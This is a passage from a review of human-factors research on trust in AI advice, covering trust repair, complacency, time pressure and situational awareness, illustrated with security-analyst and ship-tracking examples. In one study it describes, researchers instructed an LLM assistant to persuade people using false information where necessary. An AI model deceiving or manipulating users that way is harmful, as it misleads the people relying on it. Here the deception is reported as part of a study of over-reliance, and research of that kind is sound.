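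Lower average trust and smaller changes in trust after a bad start are not enough to show that an expert's trust is spoiled for good, because the tally produces the same pattern without any lasting damage. With the weights from the example above, a person who sees the right labels first would go from a trust of 0.78 at the first rating to 0.20 at the last. A person who sees the wrong labels first would go from 0.08 to 0.20. The second person's average is much lower and her ratings change much less, yet both people finish at the same level. If the damage were lasting, the two groups would still differ after the fortieth photograph, when they had seen exactly the same evidence.

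*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that the same outcome changed people's trust in a robot more when it came earlier. The tally reproduces this too. A failure on the first verdict lowers the analyst's trust by 0.25, while a failure after a hundred successes lowers it by only 0.04, because she weighs it against those successes.

Even a temporary loss of trust can waste an analyst's time. If she sees a new AI fail in its first week, she may spend the next month checking verdicts she could have accepted. The loss could also become permanent if she stopped paying attention to the AI, because she would miss the successes that might have changed her mind. The tally leaves out this possibility because it assumes that she always finds out whether the AI was right.

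### Learning without feedback

Analysts often don't find out whether the AI's recommendation was right. If an analyst closes an alert on the AI's advice and nothing happens, the alert may have been harmless, or there may be an intruder nobody has noticed yet.

In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant built on a large language model. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

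In the fifth conversation, students adopted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had evidently learned something from its record, but most still followed it even after it had been wrong all four times. Students who had the consistently wrong assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so this is another case of people relying on a system that they do not trust. One reason is that the researchers had picked a final question on which each student was especially unsure, so about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance.

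Experience with the assistants helped people only when they received feedback. Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, even though the unhelpful ones were constantly wrong.

Jones and colleagues also found that people's reliance tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Guo and Yang's participants likewise began with a generally favourable view of the drones. If analysts do the same, they will by default keep relying on the AI when they get no feedback.

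The size of these effects may not carry over to alert triage. The researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary. Talking with it changed people's answers much more than just being given its answer did. Most triage tools don't argue with the analyst, and the analyst can also look at the logs.

Feedback can cause overreactions as well. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust generally grew as they watched an AI make accurate predictions. But when they had trusted it on a case where it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next case and their own predictions got worse. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. One error is usually poor evidence about how the AI will do on the next case, even though it may be the one people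 remember most.

Learning is hardest when the AI's reliability changes. Tan et al. describe automation that degrades silently, so people have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while they work. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues warn that trust can lag well behind such a change. They point out that most experiments have used systems with constant reliability, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

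The tally illustrates the delay. Suppose the analyst's trust is 0.98 after 100 correct verdicts in a row, and attackers then adopt a technique that cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%. Even if she learns of every error, her trust will still be 0.73 after another 20 verdicts. She could adapt faster by giving old evidence less weight, but then early failures would soon stop mattering, which is the opposite of the lasting doubt that Malamas and Koutras describe.

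### Complacency

An analyst may also miss errors in plain view because she has stopped looking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence of this. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand, while automation watched four gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. The participants had to catch any it missed.

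Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe that experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. It had 24 participants, and each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (about 56%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels. All participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they were responsible for supervising it.

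The two groups performed about equally well in the first block, but the group whose automation varied in reliability did better in all eleven later ones. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the group with constant reliability still caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

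The level of reliability made no clear difference to complacency. People whose automation always missed seven malfunctions out of 16 became about as complacent as people whose automation always missed two. Average reliability was the same in the constant and changing conditions, so complacency seems to have depended on whether reliability varied. The researchers had predicted that variation would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that routine then reinforces it.

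Lack of feedback may have contributed. When a participant overlooked a malfunction, the simulator quietly corrected it after ten seconds, so someone who wasn't watching the gauges would see little sign that anything had gone wrong. An analyst who closes a real alert as harmless would likewise see little sign of the mistake.

The effect appeared only when people had other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This fits the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's later review. It also suggests that an analyst who deals with one alert at a time is safer than one who must also answer the phone and write up the last incident. Varying an AI's reliability on purpose would be a strange remedy, because it means making the AI worse some of the time.

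### Repairing trust

After a failure, a system can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or deny that it was at fault. Most experiments on these trust repair strategies involve robots, whose failures are usually easy to see, so the results are only a rough guide to what would work on an analyst.

According to research reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways to repair trust, and detailed explanations work better than generic ones. But results vary considerably between experiments, and Webb and Hunt (2026) conclude in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that no strategy has proved superior. Apologies seem to work best soon after the failure, and explanations help less when the failure was severe.

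Apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, according to studies reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), and a broken promise reduces trust more than a failure followed by a simpler response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot kept making mistakes and no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level, though the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them.

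Trust can also recover without any such effort. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. The robot's perceived reliability fell when it failed and recovered when it succeeded again, without the robot apologising or explaining itself. A success straight after a failure raised perceived reliability as much as any other success, which is further evidence against lasting damage, at least from a single failure in a short session.

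In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants' trust ratings for a bathing robot fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to their starting level even though the errors continued. The cause is unclear, but participants may have decided that the errors were minor.

That result would meet the goal of restoring trust but might not meet the goal of calibrating it, because an apology gives the analyst no information about whether the AI will be right next time. An explanation might, for instance if it included the fact that a failed log feed had affected only one hour's verdicts. But explanations can also mislead. In another experiment described in *When Robots Say No*, the explanation that repaired trust best was that outside causes were to blame. A company that sells an AI product would have a reason to prefer that explanation, whether or not it was true.

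Webb and Hunt argue that a team needs only to keep trust sufficient for the task at hand, rather than restore it to some earlier level, an approach they call trust satisficing. The amount of trust required changes with the situation. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or give people more control so that less trust is required. When people trust a machine too much for its next task, a timely warning about its limits can lower their trust.

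In a security operations centre, this might mean letting the AI close routine alerts by itself but requiring an analyst to approve anything that involves an administrator's account. An analyst who had lost some confidence in the AI could then still use it for routine alerts. The cost rule is one way to define how much trust is enough, since it sets how sure she must be that an alert is harmless before she dismisses it without checking.

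Webb and Hunt propose a framework that they have not yet tested as a whole. It depends on measuring trust during a mission from indirect signs, such as eye movements or how often people take over from a robot. Like trust repair, it can also leave an analyst trusting the AI enough to hand it a task that it isn't good enough to do. Webb and Hunt's warnings would help only if somebody already knew that the AI wasn't good enough.

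## What does time pressure do to reliance?

The time an analyst has for each alert can change within an hour, while her trust in an AI may take months to form. Time pressure could plausibly make her rely on the AI more or less. With less time to check its recommendations, she may follow them more often. But reading advice and weighing it against her own view also takes time, so she may instead go with her first impression and follow the AI less often.

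Research on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives, suggests how both could be right. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence that people start from an anchor, adjust away from it with effort, and may stop adjusting sooner when they are short of time. Time pressure should therefore keep the analyst close to the AI's verdict if it is on the screen when she opens the alert, and close to her own view if she forms that first.

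### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders using logic puzzles in which online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Participants had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The best medicine scored one point and a valid but inferior one scored half a point. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%. Some participants saw its recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

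Time pressure came from two clocks. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. After that, its numbers turned red and went negative, but participants could carry on.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks showing in every other shift. The researchers expected the clocks to increase over-reliance among people who saw the advice first. That group's over-reliance rate, which here includes following inferior advice as well as wrong advice, rose only from 51% to 56%. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the clocks had no effect (*p* = 0.13).

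People who had worked with the clocks kept up their faster pace after the clocks were removed. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the participants had learned to do the task quickly. Practice may explain part of this, since most people speed up at a puzzle after ten minutes. But if time pressure does create a habit, an analyst who gets used during a surge to accepting AI recommendations without checking them may continue when the queue is short.

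The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 new participants either clocks throughout a 20-minute session or no clocks at all.

| | Average score, without and with clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
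| Random mixture of the three | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

This time, over-reliance rose clearly when the advice came first (*p* = 0.008). It rose less when people had to answer first, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. This partly supports the anchoring account. Answering first seems to have reduced the effect of haste, but it did not make people rely on the AI less.

The extra reliance may have been reasonable. At these average speeds, a participant who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points with the clocks, compared with about 16 aliens and 12 points without them. That is a better result unless a bad prescription is much worse than an untreated patient. An analyst with a long queue may be right to accept more verdicts unchecked for the same reason. People without an AI also sped up, but their average score fell by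 15 percentage points.

The averages hide large differences between people. Those who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of the participants who had clocks and a mix of puzzle types, those who relied more heavily on the advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when it came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. It may make sense to ask only some analysts for their own verdict before showing them the AI's, although this finding comes from a small subgroup.

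### Advice that arrives a second late

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a much shorter delay. Seventeen people viewed a dark virtual landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or a non-target. The colour of a marker showed the AI's verdict, either immediately or after a delay of around a second or more. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 50% of the time if its verdict was immediate and 61% of the time if it was delayed.

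Baker and colleagues call the response to the immediate verdict "blind compliance", but people who complied blindly would hardly ever have been right when the AI was wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate timing, because the immediate AI was right 78% of the time and the delayed one 90%. That difference should, if anything, have made people warier of the immediate AI, so timing is still a plausible cause. Some people may also have pressed the button before the delayed verdict appeared, in which case they were acting without the advice rather than resisting it.

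The researchers also pooled the answers of eight people at a time into simulated teams. When the AI was wrong, these teams were right 74% of the time with the immediate verdict and 100% with the delayed one. Pooling helps most when people make different mistakes, and people who all see the same cue first tend to make the same ones. A second analyst who sees the AI's verdict upon opening an alert may therefore be a weaker safeguard than she appears. However, the members of the simulated teams never worked together.

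### Less time to look or less time to reconsider

When people answer before seeing the advice, a deadline can limit their time to examine the problem or their time to reconsider. Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, shortened the two separately. Giving people less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the advice, since someone who has already committed to an answer needs time to be persuaded to change it. Giving them less time to examine the problem had no consistent effect. These results are the best support for the prediction that haste reduces reliance.

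In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only viewing time. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered in their own time after the faces disappeared. They then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again without another look at the faces.

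Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance, but they also offer a simpler explanation. People who had only two seconds made more mistakes at first, so the system disagreed with them more often and they had more occasions to switch, even if they were no more willing to defer to it. An earlier experiment by the same team, with a face test that turned out to be easier, showed a similar but not statistically significant pattern.

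It is also unclear whether the shorter viewing time made people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

How often people switched depended heavily on how sure they had been of their first answer. Those who had called it a guess changed it to match the system on 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched on about 7% of trials in both cases. People could use their confidence to judge when they needed help, but they couldn't tell whether the system was right because they could no longer see the faces.

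### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, on a routine part of their work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with estimates from a working AI, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown, after which the screen restricted what the experts could do.

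On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without a countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they had the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 and 12.2. But the AI also introduced errors. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the threshold for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake.

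The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong recommendations that experts followed must be higher. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists find these percentages hard to judge, and some of their estimates would probably have crossed the threshold on a second attempt two weeks later even without the AI. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens, because no group repeated the task without the AI.

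Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. However, individual errors varied by about 20 points in each group of 19, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice to measure how far each expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. A score of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017). The increase is small, and part of it may have been sensible, since the experts' own estimates were worse when they were rushed. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

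### Conflicting results from drones and luggage

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports an older experiment with a similar result. People searching for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they were under time pressure. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. The researchers suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people from neglecting good automation.

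*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) did not find that benefit. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, alone or with an aid. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people working alone. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If time pressure had made people defer to the highly reliable aid, their performance should have risen towards the aid's own.

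Later papers disagree about what the luggage experiments imply for reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as a case in which people relied on automation less under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, write that the participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both descriptions could be true, because a person can reject a lot of good advice and still accept a lot of bad advice. Either would lower accuracy, so the performance results don't show which way reliance moved. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that time pressure reduces reliance, though they count against the idea that it reliably helps people use a good aid.

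In a follow-up study, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images by moving a small window over them with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag each participant examined. Those with five seconds per bag detected threats less well than those with ten, and they searched less of the bags that contained no threat. An aid that was right 85% of the time displayed its result before the search began, but it made performance worse overall.

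If participants ran out of time, the program recorded "no threat", so a slow participant would appear to reject the aid's warning, or agree with its all-clear, without having decided anything. A tighter deadline in such an experiment can make people seem to rely on warnings less even if their opinion of the aid hasn't changed. Alerts that nobody reaches in a queue are likewise treated much as if someone had judged them "no threat".

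### Less selective reliance

The main harm of time pressure may be that people become worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than that they rely on advice more or less overall. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people use automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

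In the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, Van Rossum (2025) found a related pattern among 74 people who judged images resembling QR codes with advice from an AI that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When they had enough time, they were biased against the less accurate AI. Time pressure weakened that bias but did not make them rely more on the more accurate AI. They therefore treated the two more alike, which in Lee and See's terms means their trust had lower resolution.

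Van Rossum also fitted a model in which evidence builds up until there is enough for one answer or the other. Advice mainly moved people's starting point, so they needed less evidence to agree with it. This resembles the anchoring account and helps explain why advice shown at the start might matter most when there is little time to gather evidence against it.

### Time pressure is different from high stakes

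Analysts are often short of time when a mistake would be serious. Under the cost rule, these two pressures can have opposite effects on checking, since each check delays more work when the queue is longer, but checking can be more worthwhile when an error would do more harm.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared time pressure with financial stakes by asking 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. In the ordinary condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct decision. In the high-stakes condition, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the timed condition, they had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

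The two kinds of pressure had opposite effects on speed. With money at risk, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. With a 30-second timer, they took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without it. One participant reported simply going along with the AI in the timed part but looking for typos in the rest.

The extra care did not consistently help. Putting money at risk sometimes improved how well people used the AI and sometimes worsened it, depending on the kind of explanation that came with the advice. The timer had a more uniform effect. It made people who received explanations less likely to correct a mistake when the advice was right and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. This looks like another loss of selectivity. However, in Haduong and Smith's statistical models, the type of pressure predicted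 only overall accuracy and neither of these two measures of reliance.

The task gave participants little chance to do better. People can spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Extra care does little to help someone who doesn't know what to look for. An analyst who can check a login history may gain more from slowing down when the stakes are high.

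Salatino and colleagues gave 36 cadets and officers at the Belgian military academy either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch an imaginary drone strike, with or without an AI's recommendation. The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance, but reported no effect of either time or AI on how often participants attacked. However, the share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance because it doesn't show whether people followed the advice. Participants did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions when an AI advised them or they had less time.

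### Which features of a task matter

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are hard to pool, but differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement.

| | Time limit | When advice appears | If time runs out | Result under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 60 s suggested | With the puzzle | Numbers turn red | Over-reliance up from 41% to 59% |
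| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | 60 s suggested, then 20 s to revise | After a first answer | Numbers turn red | Over-reliance up from 36% to 44%, marginal |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s | With the image | Screen restricts actions | Reliance score up from 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Hua and colleagues | 2 s to look, compared with 10 s | After a first answer | Faces vanish, answer is untimed | Switches up from 14.8% to 17.7% |
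| Rieger and colleagues | 5 s, compared with 10 s | Before the image | Counts as "no threat" | Less searching, worse detection |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 s | After a first answer | Bonus is lost | Lower accuracy, no clear change in reliance |

The best-supported predictor of how time pressure affects reliance is whether people see the advice before or after they settle on an answer. Time pressure increases reliance most clearly when the advice is available from the start. The effect is smaller when people have already committed to an answer, and Cao and colleagues found that giving them little time to reconsider can reverse it.

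How long it takes to check a recommendation probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it directly. Without a clock, Swaroop's participants spent about 76 seconds on a puzzle with the advice in view, but under time pressure they were supposed to take only 60. Accepting the recommendation was an easy way to save time. A limit that leaves room for a full check should do less harm, but Haduong and Smith's participants hurried even when they had enough time, so seeing a clock may be enough to change behaviour.

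The effect of a time limit also depends on what happens at the deadline. A strict limit should raise reliance if people can finish in time only by accepting the AI's verdict, but it will appear to lower reliance if unanswered cases count as rejections.

### From puzzles to a live queue

In the accountant's login example, the AI's verdict arrives with the alert, and a check takes ten minutes while accepting the verdict takes a moment. This suggests that analysts would rely on the AI more under time pressure. But the effect could be much larger or smaller than in these experiments, because the analysts' work differs from the experimental tasks in several ways.

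The participants who treated aliens had everything they needed on one screen, whereas an analyst has to decide which logs to open and whether to telephone someone, and she may not know how long that will take. She can also put an alert aside or pass it to a colleague, which hardly any participants in these studies could do. Her time pressure usually comes from the number of alerts waiting rather than from a countdown on each one. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point about pathologists, whose deadlines depend on how many specimens they have to examine. The clock that Swaroop's participants could see for the whole session was a little closer to an analyst's time pressure, but they lost nothing when a patient went untreated.

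The errors were also far more common than real attacks are in a security centre. Swaroop's AI gave wrong or inferior advice on 40% of puzzles, so participants who checked it were regularly reminded that it was fallible. An analyst may go for weeks without seeing a serious mistake. The sessions were also all much shorter than a night shift, and most participants had first seen the task that day.

The pathology study is closer to analysts' work in one respect, since its participants were professionals making a familiar judgement. But pathologists normally make this judgement by quick visual estimate, so ten seconds still allowed them something like their usual method. An analyst could not investigate a suspicious login at all in ten seconds. The modest rise in reliance among the pathologists may therefore understate the effect of time pressure that rules out checking altogether.

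## What do an analyst and an AI share when they share situational awareness?

An analyst who has no time to check an AI's recommendation may still notice that it doesn't fit what she already knows. If she and the AI have a common picture of the situation, that mismatch is a quick warning that one of them is wrong. How useful the warning is depends on what they share, and people use "shared situational awareness" to mean several different things.

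### One ship, four kinds of sharing

Suppose an analyst is monitoring ships near undersea cables. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. One cargo ship has just stopped broadcasting, but coastal radar still shows it moving, and an AI marks its track as suspect. The analyst and the AI could share a display, data, an interpretation or expectations.

| What they share | In this case | What can still go wrong |
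|---|---|---|
| Display | The AI's red mark appears on the map the analyst is watching | The AI may use data that the map leaves out |
| Data | Both have the radar track and the time the signal stopped | The analyst blames a broken transmitter, while the AI's label treats the silence as concealment |
| Interpretation | Both treat the ship as hiding its position | The analyst expects it to meet another ship, while the AI's forecast has it heading for a cable |
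| Expectations | Both expect it to reach the cable by three o'clock | Both may be mistaken |

An analyst and an AI can share a display, data, an interpretation or expectations. The display is the easiest to share, since the AI's output only has to appear on the analyst's screen. The other three correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. People and machines can agree at a higher level without sharing the lower ones. For example, they share an interpretation but no data if the analyst relies on a fishing crew's report to conclude that a ship is hiding, while the AI reaches the same conclusion from the radar track alone.

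### What each member needs to know

Endsley defines team situational awareness (SA), in a definition the National Academies quote, as the degree to which every member has the awareness "required for his or her responsibilities". Endsley and Jones define shared situational awareness as the degree to which members "possess the same SA on shared SA requirements". Shared awareness therefore covers only the knowledge that two or more jobs depend on.

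A team can have good shared awareness and still fail. The analyst and a helicopter controller may agree exactly on where the ship is, but the team lacks something it needs if a mechanic knows that the helicopter is short of fuel and the controller doesn't. Read literally, the definition of shared awareness would also include two people who make the same mistake.

Team members need a common view only where their tasks overlap, because sharing anything more adds to their load. The National Academies give the example of weather, which matters to an air operations officer because it delays flights and to an army officer because it slows troops and supply vehicles. Each needs a different conclusion from the same forecast. The National Academies suggest displays that let one officer call up the other's view when their jobs affect each other and that hide it otherwise.

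A warship's operations room is organised in a similar way. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) studied crews in a Royal Navy simulator of a Type 23 frigate. An observer sat behind an officer and listened to the radio exchanges. The crew usually used one radio net for the air battle and another for the surface and underwater battles. The captain and the officers in charge of each battle also shared a command line. The battle officers assign weapons to targets, so each needs to know which weapons the other has already committed, but the person tracking aircraft doesn't need most of what the submarine team hears.

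By the same reasoning, the analyst and the AI need to agree on which ship they are dealing with, how old the latest data are and what "suspect" means. She doesn't need the thousands of past voyages in the AI's training data. But the National Academies warn that mismatches are likely, because people and AI systems take in information through different sensors and interpret it with different models. Shared awareness has predicted performance in several studies of human teams, but the National Academies say it is an open question how much people and AI systems need to share.

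### What the AI can show the analyst

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes a model of what an AI should reveal about itself, with three levels that follow Endsley's. At the first level, the AI shows its goals and what it is doing. At the second, it shows the reasoning behind its actions, and at the third, what it projects will happen and how uncertain that projection is. Each level could give the analyst a different reason to doubt the verdict on the cargo ship.

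If she knew the AI's goals and current actions, she could judge whether the verdict answers her question. Someone may have set the system last week to look for smugglers, in which case "suspect" means only that the ship resembles a smuggler. She might also see that the AI has moved a patrol drone to another area and has had no new images of the ship for 40 minutes. These facts would be reasons not to act on the verdict yet, though they wouldn't show that it is wrong.

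Seeing the AI's reasoning would let the analyst compare its evidence with her own. If the AI gives the lost signal as its main reason, and she knows that a receiver on that stretch of coast failed this morning, she can discount the verdict at once. With only the verdict, she would have to guess what it was based on. Checking the stated reason takes a few seconds, whereas investigating the ship might take an hour.

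The analyst can test a projection. If the AI forecasts that the ship will turn towards the cable within 20 minutes and the ship holds its course, she has evidence against the AI's interpretation long before anyone establishes what the ship was doing. Analysts seldom get such quick feedback on a verdict. The stated uncertainty helps her decide how much weight to give a wrong forecast, since a forecast with a 55% chance of being right will often fail even if the AI's estimate is sound.

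*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes two series of simulator experiments based on the model, one with a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. It reports that people's performance improved consistently as the AI revealed more. In other experiments, the fullest display has not always produced the best performance, and information about uncertainty made a system seem easier to use in one experiment and harder in another. Better performance also does not show that people doubted the AI at the right moments, since they might do better simply by following a good AI more often.

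### Where is the awareness?

Chen and colleagues' model is about getting information from the AI into the analyst's mind, where Endsley locates situational awareness. Some researchers think it is located elsewhere. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* distinguishes three views: psychologists place awareness in people's minds, engineers place it in the objects and displays people use, and systems researchers place it in the interaction between people and those objects.

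Stanton is the best-known advocate of the systems view. He and his colleagues define distributed situational awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", whether a person or a device holds that knowledge. In their example, a fire crew's handheld gas analyser detects a dangerous level of gas, and the firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, infers danger and orders the crew back to the vehicles. The commander never learns the gas reading and doesn't need to. Stanton and colleagues conclude that sharing awareness is not always desirable, because members of a system have different purposes and their separate views only need to be compatible.

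Treating awareness as a property of the whole system helps to trace where information went missing. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), applies this idea to the crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice in the three tubes that measured airspeed left the automation without a usable reading, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, which control inputs would stabilise the aircraft, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling rapidly. An account of the system's awareness would start with the ice, earlier than an account of the pilots' awareness, which would start with their confusion.

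In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel object to this family of concepts altogether. They argue that researchers who study people at work often use "folk models", common-sense explanations that swap one label for another instead of breaking a phenomenon into measurable parts. They say that such models cannot be falsified and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example is complacency caused by automation, but critics make the same charge against situational awareness. Someone may say that the analyst missed the ship because she had lost situational awareness, then cite the missed ship as evidence that she had lost it. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend studying what people do rather than inferring uncertain states of mind.

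*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply from the distributed camp to a later paper by Dekker, agrees that the concept would deserve his criticism if it meant blaming the one broken part, usually a person. But it proposes keeping the concept and attributing the loss of awareness to the system.

Endsley (2015) replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that both groups had misunderstood her model. She argued that a display is a source of awareness but has none itself, because "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation". She also objected that attributing awareness to a system seems to imply that it is enough for the right information to be somewhere in it. The gas analyser's reading is of no use if the firefighter never looks at the meter. Stanton's side can answer that the system view is about whether information reaches whoever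 needs it. But Endsley's point matters for trust, because an analyst can't use a fact to question the AI's verdict if that fact is only in the AI's database.

Endsley's best defence against the charge of circularity is that researchers can measure awareness separately from success. They can ask the analyst where the ship is and what it will do next, score the answers against the truth, and see whether the scores predict how well the analyst does the job. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because critics have objected that her averages included only positive and statistically significant correlations.

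People can perform a task well and still score poorly on questions about the situation. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people, mostly students, classify simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Participants counted how many of seven features looked suspicious, such as a tracking signal that was off, and applied a simple rule. The features changed twice during each 12-minute scenario, so participants had to keep checking them. They classified about 81% of vessels correctly, but answered only 57% to 67% of true-or-false questions about each scenario correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They may have forgotten details by the time they were asked, or the counting rule may have let them classify vessels well without understanding much of what was happening.

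The result counts against assuming that good performance requires a good picture of the situation, and against treating awareness as another name for good performance. It is therefore fair to call the concept circular when investigators infer lost awareness from the accident itself, but much less fair when someone has measured awareness independently.

### A state to compare

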